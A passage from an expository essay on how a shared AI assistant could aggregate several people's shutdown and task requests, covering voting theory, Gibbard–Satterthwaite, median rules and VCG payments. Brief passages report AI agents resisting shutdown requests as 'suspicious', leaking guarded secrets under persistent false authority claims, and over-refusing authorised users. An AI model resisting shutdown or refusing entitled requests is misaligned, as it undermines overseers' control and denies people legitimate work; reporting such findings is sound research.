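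In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the assistant knows only which version the deletion code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the right code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. New code crashes version 1.0, for a payoff of -5, and old code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, for a payoff of -1. If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is 7/4. In both cases, "no" is evidence only that the computer runs version 1.0. The assistant can interpret it this way because both players want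 the same outcome and know the possible payoffs.

In general, a preference between actions combines what a person believes with what the person likes. Benavoli and colleagues set out the standard formula, in which the value of an action x is

ν(x) = Σ p(s) · u(x(s)).

Here p(s) is the probability the person assigns to state s, x(s) is the action's outcome in that state, and u measures how much the person likes each outcome. Many combinations of p and u produce the same value. Chloe's −5 could come from being certain that the move will work and valuing the new system at −5. It could also come from seeing an even chance of success, which she values at 2, and failure, which she values at −12, since 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−12) = −5.

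This matters more when several people share the assistant. Suppose there are two possibilities. Either Chloe just dislikes the new system, and finishing is worth 4, 3 and −5 to the three colleagues, or she has noticed that the move is corrupting files, and finishing would cost each of them 5. Ana and Ben know nothing about any corruption, so they report 4 and 3 in both cases, and Chloe reports −5 in both cases. The reports are identical, but finishing is worth 2 to the group in the first case and −15 in the second. If q is the probability of corruption given these reports, the expected value of finishing is

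2(1 − q) − 15q = 2 − 17q.

The assistant should stop if q is greater than 2/17, or about 12%. To work out q, it needs to know how often files become corrupted and how often people complain about new software, as well as the three numbers.

The example also shows that exaggeration can help the group. Adding up the reports counts Chloe's warning only once, even though the corruption would harm all three people. The assistant therefore continues, and the group loses 15. If Chloe reported −8 instead, she would save everyone's files. A designer who punishes exaggerated requests will also punish people who exaggerate because the rule gives an honest warning too little weight.

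The assistant could ask for reasons and give more weight to a claim of danger than to a complaint. But then, if Chloe merely dislikes the system, she gains by claiming to have seen corrupted files. If she would say this whether or not she had seen any, the assistant learns nothing from the claim. A damaged file that the assistant can check for itself is much better evidence. If Ana and Ben ask for a shutdown only because Chloe told them about the files, the assistant should treat the three requests as one observation, even though it can reasonably count each person's preferences separately.

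*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares existing rules on who may stop a machine and on what evidence. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, but an abrupt stop can injure riders, so London's railway byelaws set a fine for using an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Trying to prevent false alarms can also leave riders unaware of the button. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator buttons for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after the death of a rider whose clothing got caught in an escalator. California's refineries separate the warning from the decision. Any employee who sees a safety hazard in the process may call for a shutdown, and the trained operator running that unit has the power to order it. A shared assistant could use a similar rule, under which anyone can report a hazard but disliking the project doesn't count as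 one. Someone, preferably with no stake in the project, would still have to judge whether a reported hazard was real.

Current AI agents sometimes judge shutdown requests for themselves. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven models and examined the reasons they gave when they didn't comply. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. This was the most common reason given there, though a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. Agents can also be too trusting. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Better identity checks would have prevented that, but they wouldn't help with Chloe, because she is who she says she is and is entitled to make a request.

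### The request as a message in a formal model

In a December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues model a shutdown request in an assistance game as part of a message, so no physical button is needed. This fits the broad definition in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which covers shutdown requests of any form and under which the right response depends on the circumstances.

Every possible act in the model is a pair [a, x]. The first part is 1 if the assistant shuts down and 0 if it doesn't, and the second part describes what happens with the task. The human sends a message containing a*, which is 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "don't", together with a list of choices from which the assistant can learn the human's preferences. If o is the status quo for the task, the assistant then has four moves:

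- do nothing new, which carries out [a*, o] and so respects the request;
- block the shutdown, by carrying out [0, x] for some x;
- cause a shutdown, by carrying out [1, y] for some y;
- defer, which lets the human choose among the other three.

Benavoli and colleagues want the assistant never to block a shutdown that the human requested and never to cause one that the human didn't. They also want preferences about shutting down to be independent of preferences about the task, as with an emergency stop, so the value of an act is the sum of one part for the shutdown decision a and another for the task x. If the shutdown part were fixed, an assistant that had learned from a human who usually disliked shutdowns would tend to block them, and one that had learned the opposite would tend to cause them. They therefore prove that the value of shutting down has to depend on the human's request a*.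 One solution is to add a bonus γ to the value of any act that matches the request.

The bonus must be larger than anything the assistant could gain on the task by disobeying. If disobeying can gain at most 4 on one task, a bonus of 5 is enough, but over three tasks the possible gain is 12 and the assistant would disobey. No finite bonus is large enough for any number of tasks. Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a *lexicographic* ordering, in which the assistant first compares acts by whether they match the request and uses the value of the task only to break ties. No gain on the task can then make up for ignoring a shutdown request.

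The model has one human, and a* stands for what that human really wants. Strategic requests fit this model badly, even apart from the lying. Chloe's threat breaks the independence condition because she asks for a shutdown only if the assistant is going to continue, not if it is going to scale back. Many honest requests also break the condition, such as a warning about corrupted files, which applies only to the task corrupting them.

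The assistant needs a rule for combining the three people's requests into a single a*. If one request is enough, Chloe gets her shutdown in the first example without lying, and she can carry out her threat to stop the project without anyone else's support. If the assistant adds up intensities, she can report −8. Lexicographic priority raises the stakes under both rules, because once a* is 1, the assistant will stop however much Ana and Ben would lose. A majority vote removes the reason to lie, but Chloe can't stop the move on her own, even if she would lose 9 from it or is the only one who has seen the damaged files.

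## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and the rules that survive it

A majority vote on a shutdown gives Ana, Ben and Chloe no reason to lie, but the Borda count over three plans gave them one. A better counting rule would not have fixed this. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that any rule for choosing among three or more options either always picks the same person's favorite or sometimes lets someone gain by submitting a false ranking.

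Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the result precisely. Take any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. At least one of these things is true of it:

- in some situation, somebody gets a better result by submitting a false ranking;
- the rule is *dictatorial*, meaning that one fixed person always gets their favourite among the options that can win;
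- no more than two options can ever win.

Only options that can win count, so listing ten plans makes no difference if the assistant would only ever carry out two. People must also be free to hold any ranking. If a designer knows that some rankings never occur, the rule only has to work for the rest, which makes it possible to choose the office lighting by a rule that people can't manipulate. Finally, the same ballots must always produce the same winner. The Borda count with a random tie-break doesn't meet this condition, so it falls under a later theorem about rules that use chance. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether people can manipulate a rule without knowing how it settles ties.

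The theorem guarantees only that, for some combination of preferences, someone can gain by lying. How often such combinations come up and how much the liar gains depend on the rule and the people involved.

Asking for something other than a ranking doesn't help either. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a more general result about *game forms*, procedures in which each person picks an action, such as a score or a chat message, and the combination of actions fixes the outcome. Only a trivial game form guarantees everyone a dominant strategy whatever they want. The assistant therefore can't solve the problem by expecting exaggeration and correcting for it. If it discounts every complaint by half, the procedure is still a game form, and Chloe's best complaint can still depend on what Ana and Ben have sent.

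### Why a compromise invites a lie

*Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) gives a full proof that begins with two people. Suppose Ana and Ben rank three plans, the rule is strategyproof, and any plan they both rank first wins.

Under a rule that never rewards lying, a winning plan keeps winning if somebody submits a new ballot that still ranks it above every plan it was above before. If Ana submitted such a ballot and the winner changed from X to Y, somebody could gain by lying. If her old ballot ranked Y above X, someone who honestly held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If her old ballot ranked Y below X, the new one does too, so someone who honestly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

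A plan therefore can't win if both people rank some other plan above it. If it did win, they could both move the preferred plan to the top of their ballots. The original winner would still have to win, because nothing below it has moved above it, but the preferred plan would also have to win, because both people now rank it first.

Now suppose Ana wants to continue, Ben wants to shut down, and both rank scaling back second. Scaling back looks like the natural compromise, so assume the rule picks it.

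| Ballots | Ana | Ben | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Continue, scale back, shut down | Shut down, scale back, continue | Scale back |
| Ana swaps her last two | Continue, shut down, scale back | Shut down, scale back, continue | Shut down |
| Ben swaps his last two | Continue, scale back, shut down | Shut down, continue, scale back | Continue |
| Both swap | Continue, shut down, scale back | Shut down, continue, scale back | Contradiction |

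When only Ana swaps, continuing can't win, or she would have gained by lying. Scaling back can't win either, because both ballots now rank shutting down above it. So shutting down wins, and it must still win if Ben swaps too, since it stays at the top of his ballot. But if Ben swaps first, the same reasoning makes continuing the winner, and it must still win when Ana follows. The same two ballots would then have two different winners, which is impossible, so the rule can't have picked scaling back from the original ballots. The argument works for any plan that is nobody's favourite.

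The winner is therefore always Ana's favourite or Ben's. What remains is to show that it is always the same person's. Suppose Ana prevails when she wants to continue and Ben wants to shut down. Demuynck first shows that the lower places on their ballots don't affect this, and then changes the favourites one at a time:

1. Ana moves scaling back to the top of her ballot. Moving a single plan can only leave the winner as it was or make that plan win. Continuing is no longer anyone's favourite, so scaling back wins.
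2. Ben's favourite changes from shutting down to continuing. If continuing now won, then someone in Ben's place who ranked shutting down first, continuing second and scaling back last would gain by pretending to like continuing best. So scaling back still wins.
3. Ana moves shutting down to the top. As in the first step, her new favourite wins.

Ana now gets a shutdown although Ben wants to continue, the reverse of the starting point, so she gets her way on either side of the disagreement. Similar steps show the same for every other pair of favourites. With only two plans, the argument fails because there is no third plan to use as an intermediate step. Under a rule such as "shut down only if both ask", whoever wants to continue then prevails, whether that is Ana or Ben.

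To extend the proof to a larger group, Demuynck treats two members as one person by making them submit identical ballots. The smaller group has a dictator. If the dictator is one of the other members, that person is also a dictator in the full group. If it is the merged pair, the two-person proof shows that one of the two is the dictator. Other people's ballots can't affect which one, because a third person could then gain by lying to give power to the one whose preferences suited them better.

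The ban on compromises is probably the most harmful part of this for a shared assistant. Even if scaling back were worth 9 out of 10 to both Ana and Ben, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance would have to give one of them 10 and the other possibly 0.

### Leaving part of the decision to chance

In his 1977 paper, Gibbard asks whether chance can help, and opens with two schemes in which nobody can gain by lying. In the first, called *random dictatorship*, the assistant picks a ballot at random and carries out the plan ranked first on it. In the second, it picks two plans at random and holds a majority vote between them, using the ballots it has already collected. A false ranking can change the result of this second scheme only if it reverses the two plans drawn, and then it replaces the plan the voter prefers with the other one.

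Both schemes have obvious faults. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all rank continuing first, the random pair leaves it out a third of the time when there are three plans and four times in five when there are ten.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme for ranked ballots is a lottery over simpler schemes, each of which is either *unilateral*, meaning that only one person's ballot has any effect, or *duple*, meaning that only two fixed options can ever win. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended this result from rankings to game forms with any finite set of actions. He calls a game form *straightforward* if each player has a dominant strategy, whatever that player's utilities are.

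If the assistant must also never carry out a plan when everyone prefers another, and there are three or more plans, only lotteries over dictators remain. These can be very wasteful. Suppose Ana values continuing at 10, scaling back at 9 and shutting down at 0, while Ben values them at 0, 9 and 10. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each of them 5 on average, although scaling back would give each of them 9 for certain. Gibbard showed that if the scheme must also avoid any lottery that everyone would trade for a different one, only a single fixed dictator remains.

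He judged these lotteries "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. That seems too harsh for a team of three that makes many small decisions, such as who picks the music, because over time each person gets their way about a third of the time. His judgment fits a one-off decision about moving everyone's files much better.

### Demonstrations as ballots

Fickinger and colleagues apply both of Gibbard's results to an assistant that learns by watching people. In a world with finitely many states, actions and time steps, each person has a finite set of possible demonstrations to choose from. A learning method takes one demonstration from each person and returns a course of action for the assistant, which it may select at random. The demonstrations therefore serve as ballots, and the learning method is a game form. In the simplest case, where the world never changes and each person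 acts once, giving a demonstration is the same as casting a vote.

Fickinger and colleagues state in their July 2020 paper that a deterministic method can then be straightforward only if it is a dictatorship or limits the robot to two courses of action. A straightforward method that uses chance must be a lottery over unilateral and duple methods. The result for lotteries covers only *versatile* demonstrations, which are dominant for a whole region of possible preferences rather than for one exact set of values.

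A ballot affects the voter only through the result, but a demonstration also has direct consequences. Somebody who cleans the desks to mislead the robot really does spend the time cleaning desks. The July paper gives this part of the payoff a weight α:

payoff = α × (value of one's own demonstration) + (1 − α) × (value of what the robot does)

If α were 1, everyone would do what they liked best, and any learning method would be straightforward. The impossibility result therefore requires α to be small. Suppose Ana loses 2 by giving a false demonstration and gains 8 from the change in the robot's behaviour. She benefits overall if 8(1 − α) is greater than 2α, which means α below 0.8. α rises with the number of demonstrations and falls as the robot acts more often. A robot that watches each person once and then cleans the office for years has a small α, so it is close to Gibbard's setting.

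The result also depends on people being able to rank the robot's courses of action in any order. This may not hold, because a person's reward in this model is a sum over time steps, which can exclude some orders. Suppose the robot has two hours to spend on the desks or the kitchen, and it lets Ana choose the first hour and Ben the second. If the value each of them places on an hour in either area doesn't depend on how the robot spends the other hour, each does best by honestly picking the area they value more. Neither has a reason to lie, even though there is no dictator and there are three possible results (two hours on the desks, two on the kitchen, or one on each).

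This exception holds only if nobody prefers a mixture. If Ana wants one hour on each because the desks don't need cleaning twice, her best choice depends on what Ben chooses. Most real tasks have parts that interact like this, so the theorem is a good guide to what a learning method can achieve, even though it doesn't cover every world a researcher might simulate.

### Voting on two options

With two options, the only possible lie is to support the one you like less. Under a rule where extra support never makes an option lose, that lie can never make the option you prefer win. Every such rule is therefore strategyproof, whether the assistant shuts down when one person asks, when two ask, or only when everyone asks. This remains true if Ben's vote counts double.

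Rules that break this condition are easy to build by accident. For example, each request might flip the assistant between running and stopped, as either switch on a staircase flips the light. If only Ben has asked for a shutdown, a request from Chloe starts the assistant again. If she wants it stopped, she should therefore ask only if she thinks an even number of other people have asked.

As in the meeting example, a two-option vote ignores how strongly people prefer one option. In the file move, Ana and Ben gained 7 between them, so the assistant should continue if Chloe would lose 5 and stop if she would lose 9. She votes for a shutdown in both cases, so no voting rule can distinguish them. If one request is enough for a shutdown, the group gets 0 in both cases. If a shutdown needs two or three requests, the group gets 2 when she would lose 5 and −2 when she would lose 9. When the two cases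 are equally likely, every threshold gives an average of 0, while a decision based on the true values would give an average of 1.

The theorem applies again once there is a third plan, even if the team votes on only two options at a time. Suppose the assistant first holds a majority vote on whether to shut down. If it stays on, a second majority vote decides whether it continues fully or scales back to moving only the archive. Ana would hate to search for files in two places, so she prefers a shutdown to scaling back.

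| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Continue | Shut down | Scale back |
| Ben | Scale back | Continue | Shut down |
| Chloe | Shut down | Scale back | Continue |

If everyone backs their favourite, Ana and Ben keep the assistant on in the first vote, then Ben and Chloe scale it back in the second, which is Ana's worst result. If Ana instead votes with Chloe for a shutdown in the first vote, they win and Ana gets her second choice. Each vote on its own is strategyproof, but the two together have three possible outcomes, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

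### Medians on a single scale

The office lights have many possible settings. Each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Most rankings of the settings are not single-peaked, so the theorem no longer applies.

If the assistant uses the median of the reports, Ana's 20, Ben's 30 and Chloe's 70 give 30. Ben has no reason to lie because he gets his favourite. If Ana reports anything below 30, nothing changes, and if she reports more than 30, the lights can only get brighter, which she doesn't want. Chloe can only make them dimmer, which she doesn't want. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, a 2022 survey, gives the same argument for any odd number of people and adds that groups can't gain by lying together. Ana and Chloe could move the median jointly, but one of them would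 always be worse off.

The median also wins a majority vote against any other setting when the number of people is odd. Dasgupta and Maskin explain why the median and majority rule agree. They list six conditions, including strategyproofness against groups and equal treatment of all voters and all options, and show that wherever some voting rule meets all six, majority rule is the only one that does.

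A designer who doesn't need to treat all settings equally has more choice. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask people only for their favourite point, treat them all alike and never choose a point when everyone would prefer another. He showed that every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of the real ballots and a number of fixed ballots, one fewer than there are people. The designer chooses the fixed ballots in advance. With three people and one fixed ballot at each end of the scale, the fixed ballots cancel out and leave the ordinary median. With both at the bottom of the scale, the lowest report always wins.

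Evenly spaced fixed ballots give exactly the same result as strategic averaging for any group with equal weights. For three people, the ballots are 33.3 and 66.7, which puts the lights at 33.3, as strategic averaging did. In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, Renault and Trannoy (2003) found a median formula for strategic averaging that uses these same evenly spaced points. The designer can therefore get the same lights without the exaggeration, and the assistant learns that Chloe wants 70, not 100.

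| Rule | Setting | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, honest reports | 40 | 60 | 1,400 |
| Average, strategic reports | 33.3 | 53.3 | 1,533 |
| Median | 30 | 50 | 1,700 |
| Median with evenly spaced fixed ballots | 33.3 | 53.3 | 1,533 |
| Random dictatorship | 20, 30 or 70 | 66.7 on average | 2,800 on average |

If discomfort grows with the square of the distance, the strategyproof median does worse here than the average does, even when everyone misreports to manipulate the average. If discomfort grows in proportion to distance, the median does best, as it always does, because moving the lights away from it never helps more people than it hurts. Random dictatorship comes last on both measures, and its expected total of squared distances is always twice that of the average of honest reports. So strategyproofness alone is a poor reason to pick a rule, and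 a designer has to know roughly how people's discomfort grows with distance before choosing between the median and something closer to the average.

When the average is the target, evenly spaced fixed ballots are a sensible choice. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) reports a proof that no other placement stays closer to the average in the worst case. When people want opposite extremes, the rule also divides the scale in proportion to how many want each. If Ana and Ben want the lights at 0 and Chloe wants them at 100, the ordinary median sets them to 0, while the evenly spaced version sets them to 33.3.

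The assistant's three plans can also be placed on a scale from continuing to scaling back to shutting down. Of the four colleagues in the Borda example, two liked continuing best, two liked scaling back best, and all put shutting down last, so their preferences are single-peaked. If one fixed ballot for scaling back is added to settle ties, the median first choice is scaling back. Ana gains nothing by burying it, because only first choices count.

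But the assistant can't make preferences single-peaked by arranging the plans in a line. In the team where Ana likes scaling back least, the median of the members' favourites is scaling back. If Ana falsely names shutting down as her favourite, the median moves there and she gains. According to the survey, when preferences are single-peaked, at most two of any three options can be somebody's last choice among the three, because the middle one is never anyone's worst. In this team, each of the three plans is somebody's last choice, so no ordering of the plans would make the preferences single-peaked.

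Medians have a different problem when several quantities must add up to a fixed total. Suppose a robot has 40 minutes to divide among three rooms, and each of three people wants all 40 spent in a different room. The median for every room is 0, so the robot does nothing. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* develops rules for budgets with several items, but they require more than taking the median for each item.

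Fickinger and colleagues set single-peaked preferences aside altogether, because the rewards behind real demonstrations often have several peaks. This is reasonable for a robot choosing a route through a building, since two very different routes may both be good and everything between them bad. But it is too pessimistic for an assistant that sets a temperature, a meeting length or a budget for one item, where a median is easy to compute and works well.

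### Ranking people by authority

Many organisations already settle conflicting requests by following the more senior person. When the order of seniority is fixed, economists call this a *serial dictatorship*. The first person gets their favourite. If they have several equal favourites, the second person chooses among those, and so on down the list. Gibbard uses this scheme in the 1977 paper to show that his result about lotteries needs a small correction when people can report ties, because the second person's ballot can then affect the outcome and it is still strategyproof.

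Nobody in the order can gain by misstating a preference, because the person at the top gets what they ask for and everyone below chooses from a set that their own report can't change. But the assistant can't easily tell whether someone who says nothing about a choice is indifferent to it. If a chief executive orders the file move and doesn't mention timing, the assistant has to guess whether Ben may choose the date. The order also doesn't account for how much people further down stand to lose, so Chloe's 9 has no effect if Ana ranks above her and wants to continue.

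A fixed ranking also gives people a strong incentive to falsely claim that they are the chief executive or speak for her, even though they no longer gain anything by misstating their wishes.

Yang and colleagues built the benchmark Muses-Bench to test how well 26 language models apply such a ranking. In the authority task, 2 to 10 simulated users, each with a stated authority level, send requests together, and the model must follow the higher level wherever requests conflict. One part, with 304 scenarios, measures whether the model accepts the right requests. Scores on this part, which penalise both wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing, ranged from 14.8 for Llama-3-8B to 97.3 for Gemini-3-Pro. The other part, with 1,298 scenarios, measures how many checkable constraints, such as a 100-word limit, the model meets when it carries out the requests. Nearly all the models did worse when the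 requests conflicted.

| Model | Accuracy, aligned requests | Accuracy, conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

Conflict may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues reran the conflicting cases on four models, showing each model only one top-ranked user's request at a time. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, but barely changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7.1 for Claude-Sonnet-4.5. So the requests in the conflicting cases may have been harder for some models to carry out.

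In another test on the same four models, the researchers showed job titles beside the authority levels and gave the highest level to the most junior title. They told the models that authority came from owning the task, not from the title. Three models did about as well as when titles and levels agreed, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5 fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it relied partly on the titles. If a model does this, people have a reason to inflate their titles even when the official ranking ignores them.

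The benchmark tests false claims of authority in a separate task, where the model guards a secret and has a list of the people allowed to see it. Some simulated users falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or play a role. Scores varied little between these tactics, but persistence often worked. Across all conditions, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 protected the secret from 98.6% of unauthorised users in its first reply but from only 77.8% by its last. GPT-5.2 never leaked it, but by the end it gave authorised users what they were entitled to only 61% of the time.

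Giving a model verified identities doesn't reliably solve this. When Yang and colleagues added an authenticated register of users and an explicit procedure for conflicts to the authority task, accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude-Sonnet-4.5. The changes for the other two models could be due to chance. The researchers therefore recommend checking permissions outside the model. Developers train models to give some channels priority over others, such as system messages over user messages, but that doesn't help when Ana and Ben both write in the user channel.

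Yang and colleagues stress that their fixed hierarchy is a benchmark setting, not a recommendation. They would prefer to base authority on ownership, delegation and consent, and to let users contest the assistant's decisions. Their benchmark also fixes everyone's wishes, so a high score on the authority task shows that a model can follow a ranking, but not how it would respond if Chloe said she would lose 9 when she would really lose 5.

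## Payments that make honest reports the best choice

The assistant cannot use any of the strategyproof rules in the previous section to learn whether Chloe would lose 5 or 9 if it moved the team's files, but it can learn this with a rule that charges money. If the price of stopping the move is 7, Chloe will pay it if she would lose 9 and let the move go ahead if she would lose 5.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't forbid such a rule, because it applies only if people might rank the outcomes in any order. Once payments are part of the outcome, many orders make no sense. Nobody would rather have the assistant continue and pay 5 than have it continue and pay nothing. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, treats money as a yardstick for how much people care, which they can also hand to one another. The usual assumption is that people have *quasi-linear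 preferences*, so person i's payoff is

vᵢ(a) − pᵢ

where vᵢ(a) is what plan a is worth to them in money and pᵢ is what they pay. A unit of money then counts for the same amount whichever plan the assistant chooses. *Mechanisms with Payments*, a set of lecture notes, adds that this makes payoffs comparable between people. Choices between plans alone can't do that, so the assumption is doing a lot of work, and a later section asks what happens when colleagues differ in wealth.

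### Deriving the charge

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule is named after three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. Let rᵢ(a) be the value that person i reports for plan a. Under this rule, the assistant picks the plan a* with the highest total reported value.

Suppose it then paid each person the sum of what everybody else reported for that plan. Person i would end up with

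vᵢ(a*) + Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ(a*).

If i reports honestly, the assistant chooses the plan that maximises this total. A false report can only lead it to a plan where the total is the same or lower, so i has no reason to lie.

Paying out such sums would be very expensive. The assistant can get the money back by subtracting an amount that person i cannot influence, and the usual choice is the highest total the others could have had without i. The net charge is then

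pᵢ = max_b Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ(b) − Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ(a*),

which is the loss that i's report causes the others. Person i's payoff after the charge is

vᵢ(a*) + Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ(a*) − max_b Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ(b).

Person i's report can't change the last term, and reporting honestly makes the rest as large as possible. This is true whether or not the others are honest, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy. The charge is never negative, and anyone whose report doesn't change the decision pays nothing.

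### The file move with payments

Compared with stopping, the file move is worth 4 to Ana, 3 to Ben and −5 to Chloe. The total is 2, so the assistant continues if everyone reports honestly. Without Ana's report, the total would be −2 and the assistant would stop. Her report therefore lowers Ben and Chloe's combined value from 0 to −2, so she pays 2. Without Ben's report, the total would be −1, so he pays 1. Without Chloe's report, the assistant would still continue, so she pays nothing.

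If Chloe reports −8 to force a shutdown, she has to pay the 7 that Ana and Ben lose, which is more than the 5 she saves.

| Case | Decision | Ana pays | Ben pays | Chloe pays | Payoffs after charges (Ana, Ben, Chloe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe would lose 5, all honest | Continue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2, 2, −5 |
| Chloe would lose 5 but reports −8 | Shut down | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0, 0, −7 |
| Chloe would lose 9, all honest | Shut down | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0, 0, −7 |
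| Chloe would lose 9, Ana reports 7 | Continue | 6 | 2 | 0 | −2, 1, −9 |

Chloe would pay the same 7 if she reported −80. Her colleagues' reports determine the price she would pay for a shutdown, and her own report affects only whether the assistant shuts down at that price. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, go through the possible prices to prove that honesty is best in yes-or-no decisions like this one. Suppose Chloe would lose 5 from the move, and the others' reports add up to S. If S is 0 or less, the assistant stops anyway and she pays nothing. If S is between 0 and 5, her honest report leads to a shutdown, and she pays S, which is less than the 5 she would otherwise lose. If S is above 5, a shutdown would cost her more than she would lose from the move, and her honest report lets the move continue.

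An honest person can still end up worse off than if the assistant had never proposed the move. Chloe loses 5 in the first case, and when she would lose 9, she has to pay 7 to keep things as they are. Nisan's proof that nobody ends up below zero covers only plans that harm no one. Osborne and Rubinstein note that people may refuse to accept a charge for a project that doesn't go ahead. They also find the rule hard to understand, and say that people need time or experience to become convinced that honesty is best. Someone who isn't convinced may well keep exaggerating.

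The proof also assumes that each person knows what the plan is worth to them. This assumption fails if only Chloe has noticed that the move is corrupting files, a loss of 5 for each of the three. Exaggerating to save everyone's files would now cost her 7, so if she cares only about her own files, she reports −5, the move continues and the group loses 15. She would do better to show Ana and Ben a damaged file before they report. All three would then honestly report −5, and the assistant would stop the move without charging anybody.

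### Compromises and other aims

With three or more plans, payments also let the assistant choose the compromise that a strategyproof voting rule can't. Suppose again that Ana values continuing at 10, scaling back at 9 and shutting down at 0, while Ben values them at 0, 9 and 10. The totals are 10, 18 and 10, so the assistant scales back. Without Ana, the assistant would choose shutting down, which is worth 1 more to Ben than scaling back, so Ana pays 1. Ben pays 1 for the same reason. Each is left with 8, compared with an average of 5 if the assistant follows a randomly chosen ballot. If Ana claimed that continuing was worth 20 to her, the assistant would continue, but she would pay 10 and be left with nothing.

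Payments don't make every aim compatible with honesty. *Mechanisms with Payments* presents a theorem that Roberts proved in 1979. When there are three or more plans, each of which can win, and people may attach any values to them, a strategyproof rule must maximise a weighted sum of the reported values plus a fixed bonus for each plan. A designer can therefore count Ben's values double, or give shutting down a bonus. With a bonus of 3, the assistant would stop the file move even when Chloe would lose only 5 from it, and she would pay 4 for the shutdown instead of 7. But no payments can make people honest with an assistant that maximises the payoff of whoever does worst, the other aggregate that Fickinger and colleagues allow.

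### Estimating costs from choices

So far the assistant has asked for amounts of money, but few people could say to the nearest pound what a new filing system is worth to them. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) instead has people choose between pairs of options. A planner must divide a burden, such as a temporary cut in electricity use, among N people at the lowest total cost to them.

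The method relies on two assumptions. Each person's cost is a weighted sum of d known features of the plan, and only the weights are private. People also choose according to the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of picking option a over option a′ is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is how much better a is for that person. Someone who finds the options equally good picks each half the time, and someone for whom a is better by 2 picks it 88% of the time. The planner then proceeds as follows:

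1. It selects K pairs of options for each person, using a *D-optimal design*, which favours the comparisons that will narrow down the weights most. No more than d(d + 1)/2 different pairs are needed, and the planner asks about them repeatedly.
2. Each person says which option in each pair they prefer.
3. The planner estimates each person's weights by finding the values that make that person's own answers most likely.
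4. It picks the plan with the lowest total estimated cost.
5. It works out VCG payments from the estimates. These people are bearing costs, so the money goes to them, and each receives what their participation saves the others.

The payments would make honest answers exactly optimal for a person whose costs matched the estimates. In reality the estimates are slightly off, and a liar can gain at most the size of that error. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is no more than an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to

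d · √(log(1/δ) / K).

Asking four times as many questions roughly halves the most a person can gain by lying. The same limit applies to what an honest person can lose by taking part. If everyone is honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about N times that limit.

When decisions recur, the planner alternates between asking questions and acting on the answers. Stage s has K rounds of questions followed by about (5/6)·K·√s rounds of action. With K = 5, there are 4 rounds of action in the first stage and 41 in the hundredth. The planner pays everyone a fixed amount during the question rounds, so no one gains from lying in those rounds. Over T rounds, the total gain from lying grows no faster than about T^(2/3). If the number of rounds increases eightfold, this limit increases only fourfold, so the possible gain per round halves. When everyone is honest, the group's total excess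 cost grows at the same rate.

Landolt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electricity market, in which a grid operator needs households to shift 15 kilowatt-hours of heating or cooling. Each household's discomfort grows with the square of the change in each room, with true cost weights between 0.1 and 0.5. One household answered as if its weights were higher or lower than they were. They compared the method with a *pay-as-bid* rule, which pays each household its own estimated cost. After 1,000 questions, the household's largest gain in any run was as follows.

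| False shift in the household's weights | Pay-as-bid | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

The gains from lying under VCG are about as small as the ordinary variation between runs. But lying sometimes helped the liar when the planner asked few questions, and people are unlikely to answer 1,000 questions about a file move. The simulated household also lied in only one way, by shifting all its weights together, and the honest answers followed the assumed model perfectly, which real people's answers may not do.

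The planner also needs to know how consistently each person chooses, because otherwise a mild preference expressed consistently looks the same as a strong one expressed carelessly. Landolt and colleagues suggest offering the same option with two different payments and seeing how reliably the person takes the larger one, which again uses money as the measure.

### Charging for influence over training

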